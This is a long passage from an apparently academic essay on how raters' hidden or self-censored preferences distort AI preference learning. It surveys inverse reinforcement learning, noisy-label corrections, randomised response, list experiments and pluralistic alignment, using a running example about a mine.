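A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is probably longer, because it has to specify each of her biases and its strength. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a person's real goals from their exact opposite. Someone who pursues her goals fairly well behaves just like someone who pursues the opposite goals equally badly, and the two descriptions are about the same length.

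The argument is less certain in places, because simplicity depends on the programming language and the claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture with informal support. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that people's judgements about motives contain information that the behaviour does not.

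People infer each other's motives all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do so, people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They conclude that a value-learning system needs such assumptions too, not that value learning is hopeless.

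People can hide a preference rationally. Like Kuran's frightened rioter, the teacher may be making her best choice when she praises the mine in front of the parents. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people can have several reasons for doing the same thing. A developer therefore has to assume something about the teacher's audience as well as her mistakes.

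### Learning people's biases from data

One reply to Armstrong and Mindermann is to make a few weak assumptions and learn the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this on simulated people who moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some were perfectly rational, while others had a bias such as impatience or overconfidence, and half of them also chose with some randomness.

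The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that her rewards were known for some tasks or that she was close to rational. They scored each method by how much of the available reward an agent would collect if it pursued the rewards the method had inferred.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67% |
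| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn her biases from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn her biases, starting from a rational planner | 86% |
| Learn her biases without that starting point | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without a normative assumption, the method learned almost nothing useful. The successful methods used a neural network to imitate the person's planning. When the person was perfectly rational, these methods scored about 87%, compared with 98% for an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the person's biases, at least with the networks of the time.

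If a developer has both confidential and ordinary choices on one subject, it could use that subject like a task with known rewards, estimating how often people hide their preferences there and applying that rate to another subject. This works only if people hide their preferences at similar rates on both subjects, and Shah and colleagues expect people's biases to differ between tasks. For example, raters who hide their views on mines might be open about religion.

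Sometimes a bias makes preferences easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person stays away from a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward. Similarly, raters who change their answers when they feel watched reveal something that consistent raters do not, provided the developer sees both answers and knows which one they gave under observation.

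### How accurate does the behavioural model have to be?

No behavioural model is perfect, so it matters whether a small mistake in the model leads to only a small mistake about preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a nearly correct model can lead to a hugely wrong reward function if the person happens to deviate from the model on exactly the actions that the observer recorded.

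They consider such cases unlikely. They proved that, under a condition called log-concavity, the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as some reward rises does not become attractive again as that reward rises further. Small errors in the model also led to small errors in the inferred reward in their simulations and in a test using data from people playing a video game.

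Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They proved that an observer who is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or what their actions lead to cannot rule out a very large error in the inferred reward function. A mistake about how randomly people choose does much less harm, because the inferred reward function still ranks ways of behaving correctly. Skalse and Abate also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the two rank ways of behaving in opposite orders.

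This objection applies to hidden preferences. If 52% of raters prefer A and 5% of those hide it by choosing B, observed support for A is 49.4%. The reward difference moves only from +0.08 to −0.02, a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure, but B now ranks first. A reversal takes much more hiding when opinion is lopsided. If 80% prefer A, more than 37.5% of them would have to choose B for B to rank first.

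Neither paper studied social pressure. Skalse and Abate's results also concern what an observer can guarantee in the worst case, so they do not show that typical errors are large.

### Corrections for noisy labels

Another group of researchers treats misreported choices as noisy labels, meaning records that are sometimes wrong. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) assume that each recorded choice is the reverse of the true one with the same probability, ε, whichever answer the rater prefers. Let *L* be the penalty a model receives for disagreeing with a choice. Their method replaces it with

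[(1 − ε) × L(recorded choice) − ε × L(reversed choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the subtraction cancels the influence of the wrong labels. However, the method needs more data, because the proven limit on its error grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − 2ε), a factor of 1.4 when ε is 15% and 5 when it is 40%.

For a single comparison that many raters have judged, the correction amounts to

corrected share = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

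In the mine example, 30% of A's supporters misreport and none of B's do, so a developer who assumed equal rates might choose the average, 15%. The correction would then change the estimate of A's support from 42% to (0.42 − 0.15) / 0.7, or 39%, which is further from the true figure of 60%.

Errors that are equally common in both directions pull any share towards 50%, so correcting for them pushes it away from 50%. If ε is below one half, this correction can never turn an apparent minority into a majority. An ε of 90% would give the right answer here, but it would mean assuming that nearly every rater misreports. An earlier method, conservative DPO, makes the model less confident instead. It would move the 42% to 44%, which is still below 50%.

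Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that ε is known. In practice, they tune it by cross-validation, testing different values on data kept out of training. This would not expose the problem if the same raters supplied that data under the same pressure.

Newer methods let the error rate vary between comparisons. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate it from the length of the two answers, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the model being trained scores them. In one test, they reversed 40% of the labels using a formula based on such features. A small model trained with their method identified the preferred answer 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the next-best method.

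However, their features stay the same if the two answers swap places, so each comparison still has one error rate for both directions. The method could learn that raters make more mistakes with long answers, but not that raters avoid criticising mines. It can reverse a label when it estimates an error rate above 50%, but in the mine example the estimate would again need to reach 90%.

Qu and colleagues let the error rate differ by direction and correct for the errors by giving some choices more weight. In the mine example, recovering the true 60% would require counting each choice of A 2.07 times as much as each choice of B. But the right weight depends on the true share, which the developer is trying to find.

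To avoid needing a set of sincere choices, they translate each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjust the weights so that the model's preferences stay consistent. This probably wouldn't detect hiding, since a model that has learned to prefer praise for the mine should still prefer it after translation. Their tests used only random errors. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does better on simulated errors that depend on features of the comparison. One version reversed between 27% and 85% of the wrong labels, and 98–99% of its reversals were right. But its best overall results came from tuning it on clean data, which for the mine would mean sincere choices.

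Research on image labels has reached similar limits. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) note that error rates that vary from image to image cannot be identified without further assumptions. They assume that similar images have similar error rates. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three labels per item are enough, provided each carries some information about the truth.

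Three ratings of the mine answers would not be enough, because the proof relies on each item having one true label. A photograph of a cat or a dog has one, but raters' actual opinions about mines differ. A developer could treat each rater's private preference as the true label and ask her three times, but a rater who fears the client will probably give the same false answer every time.

### What the choices still show

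Although the choices don't reveal true support, a developer can use them to set limits on it. If nobody falsely chooses A, then *f* is zero and true support is

p = q / (1 − h)

It must be at least 42%, the share of raters who chose A openly. The upper limit depends on how many of A's supporters could be hiding:

| Largest possible hiding rate among A's supporters | True support for A |
|---|---|
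| 0% | 42% |
| 10% | 42–47% |
| 16% | 42–50% |
| 30% | 42–60% |
| 50% | 42–84% |

A developer who is confident that at most 30% of A's supporters hide their preference can therefore say that between 42% and 60% of raters prefer A. That range includes 50%, so the developer still can't tell whether most raters prefer A. Most raters prefer A only if more than 16% of its supporters are hiding their preference.

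Both assumptions need evidence. Some raters might think the client is an environmental group and falsely choose A. If up to 5% of B's supporters did so, the lower limit would fall to 39%. Evidence for the 30% cap could come from surveys designed to protect people's privacy, which can estimate how many people hide their preferences.

### Evidence that narrows the range

Choices made in private are the most direct evidence, as in the experiment with untraceable raters proposed earlier. If all the raters trust that they can't be traced and answer sincerely, the result estimates true support for A. If only some of them trust this, the result still raises the lower limit on that support, as long as nobody falsely chooses A.

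A developer can also use a change in exposure that is unrelated to raters' preferences. Suppose a fault on the rating platform hides everyone's identity from the client for a week, the raters know about it, and support for A rises from 42% to 51%. The fault didn't change what raters think of mines, so at least 51% must prefer A. If at most 30% of A's supporters hide in a normal week, the upper limit is still 60%. The range narrows from 42–60% to 51–60%, so the developer can tell that A has a majority without knowing how many raters were still hiding during the fault.

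*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) contains a related proof for images that error rates are identifiable if researchers can separate the features that contribute to labelling errors from those that determine the true label. In the mine example, exposure to the client contributes to the errors, and the fault changes that exposure without changing the raters' preferences.

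The reasoning fails if preferences change at the same time. A mining disaster that week might turn people against mines, and an announcement about privacy might attract a different group of raters. Randomly choosing which raters are exposed would avoid both problems.

It also helps to observe the same people in both settings. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) study choices that can depend on how the options are presented. With plausible assumptions, they can identify the preferences of people who choose the same option regardless of presentation. To recover everyone's preferences, they also need to know how people's preferences relate to their sensitivity to presentation.

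The platform fault shows why. Suppose the same raters worked in both weeks, with 42% choosing A both times, 49% choosing B both times, and 9% switching from B to A. Only 46% of the consistent raters chose A. They are unrepresentative of the whole group because only supporters of A had a reason to switch.

Even with a rater's public and private choices, the developer has to assume that the private ones are more sincere. A rater who chooses B when the client can see her and A when it can't may be hiding her support for A. Or she may prefer B and choose less carefully when nobody is checking. Even if she considered both choices carefully, the developer needs a normative assumption about which one shows what she wants.

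## Which ways of asking bring out what people hide?

In the 1940s, Gallup and other polling firms tried to get around people's caution by having them mark their views on a ballot and put it in a box labelled "secret", according to *Unbiased and Accurate* (Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud, 2025). Later methods disguise each answer, pay people to be honest or replace the human interviewer with a computer. An AI developer could use such methods to estimate how many raters hide a preference, which it can't learn from their ordinary choices.

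### Masking each answer with chance

In randomised response, which Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, a chance device masks each person's answer, but researchers can still calculate the group average. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 adults about the mine this way. Each person privately spins a spinner that points to "I want the mine closed" with probability *p*, and otherwise to "I do not want the mine closed". The person reports only whether the statement it points to is true for them.

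If π is the share who want the mine closed, the expected share of "true" answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The researcher knows *p* and observes λ, so she can solve for π:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If *p* is 0.75 and 40% of people answer "true", the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%.

Masking makes the estimate less precise. Karmakar and Ghosh (2025), in *Optimal Differentially Private Randomized Response Designs to Collect Sensitive Binary Data*, give the variance for *n* people as

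(1/n) × [1 / (16(p − ½)²) − (π − ½)²]

The standard error, the square root of the estimate's variance, is about 3.1 percentage points here. A direct question would have a standard error of 1.4 points if everyone answered honestly, so randomised response needs about 4,600 people to match the precision of 1,000 honest direct answers.

The masking doesn't completely hide the teacher's view. If the researcher knows only that 30% of the town opposes the mine, an answer of "true" raises the chance that the teacher opposes it from 30% to 56%. Computer scientists measure this leak with local differential privacy, where "local" means that people mask their answers before anyone else receives them. A method satisfies it at level ε, called the privacy budget, if no report is more than e^ε times as likely from a person with one true answer as from a person with another. Warner's design has a budget of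 ln(p / (1 − p)). With a *p* of 0.75 that is ln 3, or about 1.1, because an opponent of the mine is three times as likely as a supporter to report "true". *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) notes that, with suitable settings, randomised response gives the least variable estimate of any yes-or-no method with the same budget.

Some designs protect people less than they seem to. Karmakar and Ghosh examined an online survey that asked Americans whether they had ever put misleading information on a tax return. A chance device assigned one respondent in 12 to say "no", two in 12 to say "yes", and the rest to answer truthfully. A "yes" was therefore 5.5 times as likely from someone who had misled the tax office as from someone who had not, so respondents who worked this out had good reason to worry.

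*Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) also applies the idea to preference data. A randomiser reverses each rater's choice with probability 1 / (e^ε + 1) before the learning system receives it. Warner's formula is then the same as the correction for noisy labels in the previous section. That correction failed in the mine example because the developer didn't know the error rate and the errors ran in one direction, but here the developer sets the rate, and it is the same in both directions. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) shows that this simple method can reach the theoretical limit on accuracy for private labels.

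Repeated ratings weaken the protection. Suppose the teacher judges 20 pairs of answers about mines, always prefers the critical one, and her device reverses a quarter of her choices. About 15 of the recorded choices will favour criticism. Someone who always prefers criticism is about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as likely to produce a record with 15 such choices as someone who always prefers praise. A developer would have to limit how many comparisons each rater makes on one subject.

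When the masking happens also matters. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, trained language models on answers from the World Values Survey. They combined people's answers to each question into one label, which they randomised. This makes it harder to extract the survey data from the finished model, but it can't reassure a respondent who has already given her real answer to an interviewer. Their best result with randomised response used a budget of 16, at which the method changes almost no labels. In another test, they compared the models with the spread of opinion in different countries. Training reduced the error from 0.37 to 0.18 without privacy protection and to 0.19 with a budget of 5. With the stronger protection of a budget of 1, the error fell only to 0.29, less than half of the improvement achieved without protection.

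### Hiding an answer in a total

In a list experiment, a researcher might randomly divide 1,000 people into two groups of 500. The control group reads four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the treatment group reads the same four plus "I want the mine closed". Each person says only how many of the statements are true for them. If the control group averages 1.9 and the treatment group 2.2, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% of people want the mine closed.

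If the totals have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, the standard error is

√(1/500 + 1/500) = 0.063

The list estimate has a typical chance error of 6.3 percentage points, more than four times the 1.4 points for a direct question. The error is larger because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add noise. Suppose people are less honest when asked directly, so that the direct estimate is 5 points too low. Its typical total error, which combines bias and chance, is then √(5² + 1.4²), or 5.2 points, so the direct question is still more accurate than the list.

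Larger samples reverse this, because they reduce chance error but not bias. The table shows the typical total error in percentage points when 30% of people hold the view and everyone follows the instructions.

| People asked | Direct question with a 5-point bias | Randomised response (*p* = 0.75) | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

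The lists that Blair and colleagues collected are a little less noisy than this one. According to their *Errata*, a typical list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate than a direct question only if the direct question's bias is above 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Since the biases they found are usually below 10 points, which method is more accurate often depends on the sample size.

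Comparing groups with a list experiment takes far more people. With 2,000 respondents, a list experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if they differ by more than 20 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take roughly 32,000 people.

Researchers can reduce the noise by giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on one of them, which roughly halves the variance. They can also choose harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person, so that most people's totals are similar. Another option is to ask everyone directly and use the list only for people who don't admit to the view, which has cut the variance by 12% to 50%.

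### What large preference datasets change

An AI developer with 100,000 raters could use methods that are too noisy for an ordinary poll. The developer could also offer stronger privacy, because the privacy budget in Warner's design doesn't depend on the number of people. At a budget of 0.1, the teacher's answer would reveal almost nothing about her. The standard error would be about 32 points with 1,000 people, which is too large to be useful, but about 3.2 points with 100,000.

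However, if 100,000 comparisons are spread equally over 500 subjects, each subject gets only 200 answers. With 200 answers, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for randomised response with a *p* of 0.75 and 14 for the list experiment. The effective sample size is even smaller if the same raters supply many of the answers.

The two methods would also produce different data. Randomised response gives the developer a masked choice for each comparison, which can be used in training with a correction for the masking. With a list, the developer could show one group of raters four pairs of answers, show the treatment group the same four plus a pair about the mine, and ask each rater only how many times they prefer the left-hand answer. This would estimate how many raters prefer criticism of the mine, but it would leave no individual choices to train on.

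A large sample also can't correct errors that people make because they misunderstand or distrust the method. If a tenth of the people who don't hold a view appear to hold it, a survey of a million people will be just as wrong as a survey of a thousand.

### Why the disguises often fail

A list experiment assumes that people count the sensitive statement honestly and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others, as Blair, Coppock and Moor set out in their article's supplementary materials. The first assumption can fail when all four harmless statements are true of an opponent of the mine. Her honest total would be five, which would reveal her view, so she may say four.

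The second can fail when people are eager to distance themselves from the sensitive statement. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, asked 1,965 people in Spain how many groups on a list they disliked. The control list contained trade unionists, multi-millionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the treatment list added immigrants. Left-leaning respondents who saw the longer list reported disliking fewer groups on average, which implied that minus 11% disliked immigrants. When asked directly, 5% said they did. Rinken and colleagues suggest that some people lowered their total by more than one to make their tolerance unmistakable. The negative result passed only a lenient statistical test, so it could be due to chance.

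Randomised response can alarm people who have nothing to hide. Someone who supports the mine may get the statement "I do not want the mine closed" and worry that an honest "true" will look like opposition. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (2018) found in nine experiments that this worry could push estimates below those from direct questions, and sometimes below zero. The problem disappeared when the behaviour was desirable or the researchers merely presented it as desirable.

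Some people don't follow the device's instructions. Karmakar and Ghosh cite a 1982 study of college students' experiences related to homosexuality, in which 25% of those instructed to answer "yes" did not. Suppose the researcher in the mining town uses a coin and asks people to say "yes" on heads and answer truthfully on tails. If 30% want the mine closed, 65% should say "yes". If a quarter of those who get heads refuse, only 52.5% will say "yes", and the formula will give 5% instead of 30%.

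Better instructions may not solve this. Bursztyn and colleagues describe experiments in which over 79% of participants said they completely understood randomised response, but fewer than 23% trusted it to keep them anonymous. An obvious privacy measure can also make a question seem more dangerous.

An estimate of an embarrassing behaviour can rise because people answer more honestly or because confused people report things they haven't done. Researchers have often treated a higher estimate as a more honest one. By that standard randomised response works well, since one review found that it raised estimates by 11 points on average. Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent (2025), in *Lies in disguise*, surveyed 3,383 Ugandan businesses and could check the answers against tax records. They compared direct questions, lists, randomised response and a payment for honesty. The four methods gave very different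 estimates of tax evasion but were about equally accurate. Bursztyn and colleagues put the list method's false positive rate in this research at about 18%, compared with 5% for direct questions.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Of 1,000 firms, 300 evade tax.

| | Evaders counted as evaders | Honest firms counted as evaders | Estimated evasion | Firms counted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
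| Direct question | 45 | 35 | 8% | 710 |
| Complicated method | 136 | 126 | 26% | 710 |

The complicated method's estimate is close to the true 30%, but only because two large errors nearly cancel out. In a district where every firm was honest, it would give an estimate of 18% evading tax. A developer who used it to measure hidden opinions could likewise wrongly infer hidden dissent among raters who had already said what they thought.

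Randomisation doesn't always fail. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Eliciting Private Information with Noise*, Blume, Lai and Lim found that people gave truthful answers significantly more often with randomisation than without it. But a careful laboratory test doesn't show that hurried raters would understand or trust the procedure.

### Anonymous ballots

Crépon and colleagues revived a method like Gallup's secret box. They asked 8,385 people in Egypt who had applied to employment programmes whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Each person wrote the answer on an unsigned sheet, folded it, put it in a transparent bag and mixed it with the sheets already there. Everyone also answered a direct question and took part in a list experiment.

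The list experiment found more people planning to migrate than the direct question did. The ballots gave an estimate similar to the list experiment's and were about as precise as the direct question. They showed that the employment programmes had reduced men's plans to migrate, an effect that the list experiment was too noisy to detect. There is no official record of people's plans to check the ballots against, so the study can't confirm that they were right. Individual answers from the two methods seemed consistent among men but not among women.

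People can see how a bag of folded papers protects them without understanding a formula. Raters on a website have no such visible protection, but a platform could imitate the bag by removing account details from ratings and releasing them only in large, shuffled batches. Raters would still have to trust that the platform did this.

The disadvantage is that nobody can link the answers to anything else. Crépon and colleagues used coloured paper to mark who had taken part in a programme and wrote each person's gender on the sheet. A developer could add a few facts in the same way, but a ballot marked "teacher, mining town" might fit only one rater and so identify them.

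### Paying people to be honest

A company can't check whether the teacher's opinion of the mine is her real one, so it can't pay her for a correct answer. Peer prediction avoids this problem by scoring each answer against other people's answers. A crude version scores agreement, which rewards guessing the majority's view. In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec designed a better one, the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

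Each person answers the question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score for answer *k* is

ln(share who gave answer *k* / average predicted share for *k*)

(The average is a geometric mean.) A separate part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

The method depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Suppose everyone in town starts out thinking that either 20% or 60% of residents oppose the mine, with equal probability. The teacher opposes it, which makes the higher figure seem more likely to her, so she expects 50% opposition on average. A supporter expects 33%. The teacher therefore thinks the average prediction will probably be too low, which would make opposition surprisingly common.

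If everyone else is honest, she can expect to gain 0.11 points by answering truthfully and lose 0.19 by lying. A supporter can expect to gain 0.05 by telling the truth and lose 0.28 by lying. Nobody gains by being the only one to lie, so honesty is an equilibrium.

This result assumes a large group of people who start from shared beliefs, update them in the same way and care about the score. It also assumes that each person expects the others to be honest. Other equilibria exist, including some in which nobody's answer reveals anything. If the teacher thinks most opponents will pretend to support the mine, the calculation above does not apply to her.

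Payment doesn't remove the fear of exposure either. At $1 per point, honesty is worth about 30 cents to the teacher. If she sees a 1% chance that the client will read her answer and cut off $500 of future work, her expected loss is $5. The platform also has to link her score to her account to pay her, which may make her feel easier to trace. In the Ugandan tax survey, the truth serum was no more accurate than the other methods.

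### Talking to an AI interviewer

People misreport somewhat less when no human is listening. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a Norwegian experiment that randomly assigned people to a phone or web interview after the 2019 local election. False claims of having voted were more common by phone (4.2%) than online (2.8%).

An AI interviewer could keep that advantage and still ask follow-up questions. In Uganda, some human interviewers carried out the same survey more carefully than others, whereas software could give everyone the same instructions and a practice round. In the earlier study, people disclosed more to an animated character when they thought a computer controlled it, which also suggests that AI interviewers might help.

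An AI interviewer removes the human listener but usually leaves a long transcript, and the teacher may care more about who will read it than about who is asking. Wen and Li later identified a few of the people in anonymised conversations that Anthropic had collected with an AI interviewer. Researchers could separate the effect of who asks from the effect of who reads by randomly assigning people to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a written form, and independently varying who they are told will read their answers.

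### A way to collect feedback from raters

A developer should first find out what raters are afraid of, because each method addresses a different fear. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend matching methods to motives, and their advice can be adapted to rating work:

| What worries the rater | What might help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Losing pay or work | Guaranteed pay with shuffled ballots, or randomised response on her own device | She doubts the anonymity or misunderstands the instructions |
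| Other people's judgement | A private form, an anonymous ballot or a list | A heavy emphasis on privacy signals danger |
| Thinking badly of herself | Neutral wording, or questions about what her friends think | She misjudges her friends, or the wording suggests an answer |

Lists and randomised response can't help with the last of these worries, because they don't hide the answer from the rater herself. Questions about friends also work badly when many people conceal the same view, as at the stalled staff meeting.

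The developer would then randomly assign raters to normal accounts or untraceable ballots for a small share of the work, as in the experiment proposed earlier, but would guarantee everyone's pay so that only visibility differed. *Social Desirability Bias In Online Surveys*, which reports experiments in the United States and Denmark, argues for making a single change of this kind at the start of a survey, so that researchers can check that participants noticed it and measure its effect on many questions. The developer should also ask whether raters believed the ballots were untraceable, since Karpa's assurance of encryption in Kazakhstan had no detectable effect.

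Careless raters are harder to remove when ratings can't be traced. Each ballot could therefore include a comparison in which one answer is obviously better, and the developer could discard ballots that have the wrong choice marked without knowing who cast them.

The next step is to estimate hiding rates by subject and group. Suppose 42% of visible raters choose an answer that criticises the mine, compared with 60% of untraceable ones. If nobody falsely chooses criticism and the untraceable raters are sincere, the hiding rate is

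1 − 0.42/0.60 = 30%

With 1,000 raters in each condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 36%. With 100 in each, it runs from about 10% to 50%, too wide to be of much use. A developer who wants separate estimates for many groups would have to recruit far more raters or assume that similar groups hide their views at similar rates.

Finally, the developer would apply the estimates to the rest of the data. The untraceable ballots provide the estimate of true support that the developer lacked when trying to reweight the mine comparisons in the previous section.

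Applying the correction to new comparisons requires another assumption, about how much raters hide on them. Suppose 35% of visible raters choose criticism in a new pair of answers about mines. If 30% of those who prefer criticism hide it, as before, true support is 50%. If hiding instead lowers support by the same 18 points as before, true support is 53%. The developer can test which rule works better by collecting some untraceable ballots on the new pairs and comparing them with each rule's estimate, calculated without those ballots.

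## How should an AI that serves people who disagree allow for hidden views?

A developer with a good estimate of how many people hide a view still has to decide how an AI system should use it. That decision depends on which kind of pluralistic alignment the developer wants, because hidden views cause a different problem for each kind.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) define three forms of pluralism in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. One is Overton pluralism, in which a model gives every reasonable answer to a question. It is named after the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. To find such answers, the researchers suggest surveying people and keeping the views that reach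 a minimum level of support.

A hidden view may not reach that level. If a share *p* of people hold it and their hiding rate is *h*, it makes the list only if

p × (1 − h) ≥ minimum support

If the minimum share for including a view by its popularity is 10%, a view that 15% of people hold falls below it once more than a third of them hide it. A view that 40% hold stays at or above the minimum unless more than three-quarters of them hide it. Self-censorship is therefore more likely to remove a small group's view from a range of answers than a large group's, although a small group's view can still qualify on the evidence.

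Giving several answers can also create false balance by making a fringe view seem as common as a popular one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing the support for each answer, but then the developer again needs to know accurately what share of people hold each view. For example, a chatbot might list closing the mine as a reasonable position but wrongly add that hardly anyone in mining towns holds it.

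A steerable model adopts a perspective on request, such as that of a teacher in a mining town who wants the mine closed. It needs a good description of what such teachers think, however many there are. If they keep quiet, the model has to learn about them from their opponents, or from the few who speak up and may hold stronger views. It might then portray the teacher as an angry campaigner, when she actually worries about her pupils' parents losing their jobs as well as about the river. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model given a perspective can change its answer without representing that perspective faithfully. Confidential interviews with a few dozen teachers would probably help more here than a yes-or-no survey of thousands.

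A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. Researchers might want such a model to simulate a survey. Hidden views damage this form of pluralism most directly, because it depends on getting the share of each answer right. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that developers have to estimate the population's answers, so the target is uncertain.

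### When support lies between 42% and 60%

In the earlier rating example, 42% of raters chose an answer that criticised the mine. True support for that answer was between 42% and 60% if at most 30% of its supporters hid their view and nobody chose it without agreeing with it. That estimate is precise enough for a model that gives a range of answers to include the criticism, and a steerable model doesn't need an estimate. The uncertainty matters if the model has to match the population's views or the developer has to choose one default answer.

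The simplest solution is to use the midpoint, 51%. This is also the cautious choice for matching a population, because it can be wrong by at most 9 points, while either end of the range could be wrong by 18. But using the midpoint assumes that about 18% of the supporters are hiding their views, and nothing in the raters' choices supports that number over any other.

Choosing a default is harder. Suppose each person gets one point if the default is the answer she prefers, half a point if it presents both sides, and nothing if it is the other answer. The table shows the total points for 100 people.

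| Default answer | If 42% prefer criticism | If 51% do | If 60% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticises the mine | 42 | 51 | 60 |
| Praises the mine | 58 | 49 | 40 |
| Presents both sides | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A developer who uses the midpoint will choose criticism, which beats the balanced answer by one point. A developer who guards against the worst case will choose the balanced answer, which guarantees 50 points, compared with 42 for criticism and 40 for praise. But if 60% of people actually prefer criticism, the balanced answer scores 10 points less than criticism would. The choice also depends on how much people like balanced answers. If each person got only 0.4 points from one, criticism would guarantee more.

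When the range of possible support is wide, guarding against the worst case can mean giving up a lot. If up to half of the supporters might be hiding their views, true support could be anywhere from 42% to 84%. The balanced answer still has the best guarantee, but it might now give up 34 points.

Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that guard against a different kind of bad outcome, in which some people do very badly. If person *i* gets *uᵢ* from an answer, the answer's value to *n* people is

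W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

When α is 0, this is the average. As α grows, the least satisfied people count for more, until only the least satisfied person counts. The balanced answer then wins whatever share of people holds each view, because each one-sided answer leaves somebody with nothing. So the developer only needs to know that some people hold the hidden view. But one person who claims to be miserable can decide the outcome.

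If a user asks what people think, the chatbot can report the uncertainty instead of resolving it. It could say that 42% openly preferred criticism and that the true figure may be as high as 60% if three in ten of those who prefer it kept quiet. This is better than giving the midpoint because the user can see which assumption the higher figure rests on. However, Sorensen and colleagues note that language models struggle to convey how much support or certainty an answer has. A range also doesn't settle which default the developer should choose.

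### Why demographic weights can make the error worse

Pollsters often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting. If a group makes up 60% of the population but only 50% of the sample, they count each of its members a little more. This works if the people in the group who answer resemble those who don't, which isn't the case when fear keeps some of them from answering.

Suppose a town has 600 adults in mining families and 400 in other households. In the mining families, 240 people oppose the mine, but only a quarter of them say so on the town forum, while half of the supporters post. In the other households, 240 people also oppose the mine, and half of each side posts. Opponents then make up 180 of the 440 people who post, or 41%, although they are 48% of the town's adults.

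Mining families wrote 55% of the posts but make up 60% of the town, so an analyst who weights by household type counts their posts more heavily. Because those posts are the most misleading, the estimate moves further from the truth, falling from 41% to 39%.

To correct this, the analyst needs to know how often each side posts. In the whole town, opponents post 75% as often as supporters. The table shows the results of applying that ratio to both groups and of using a separate ratio for each.

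| Opposition to the mine | Truth | In the posts | One ratio for everyone | A ratio for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining families | 40% | 25% | 31% | 40% |
| Other households | 60% | 60% | 67% | 60% |
| Town, weighted by group size | 48% | 39% | 45% | 48% |

The single ratio corrects the mining families too little and adds hidden opponents who don't exist to the other households. This makes the gap between the groups look like 36 points when it is 20. A steerable model trained on these figures would exaggerate how much the two kinds of household disagree, much as opposite pressures did in the example of the two neighbourhoods.

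Even an accurate figure for how often a group's members hide their views can mask differences among them. A miner's widow with a pension may speak more freely than a miner with a mortgage, though both belong to mining families.

### Preferences that depend on something unrecorded

A developer can at least record household type. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when feedback depends on information missing from the data, which they call hidden context. It could be who the rater is, which instructions she followed or her mood. Whether she thought the client was watching would also count.

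They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

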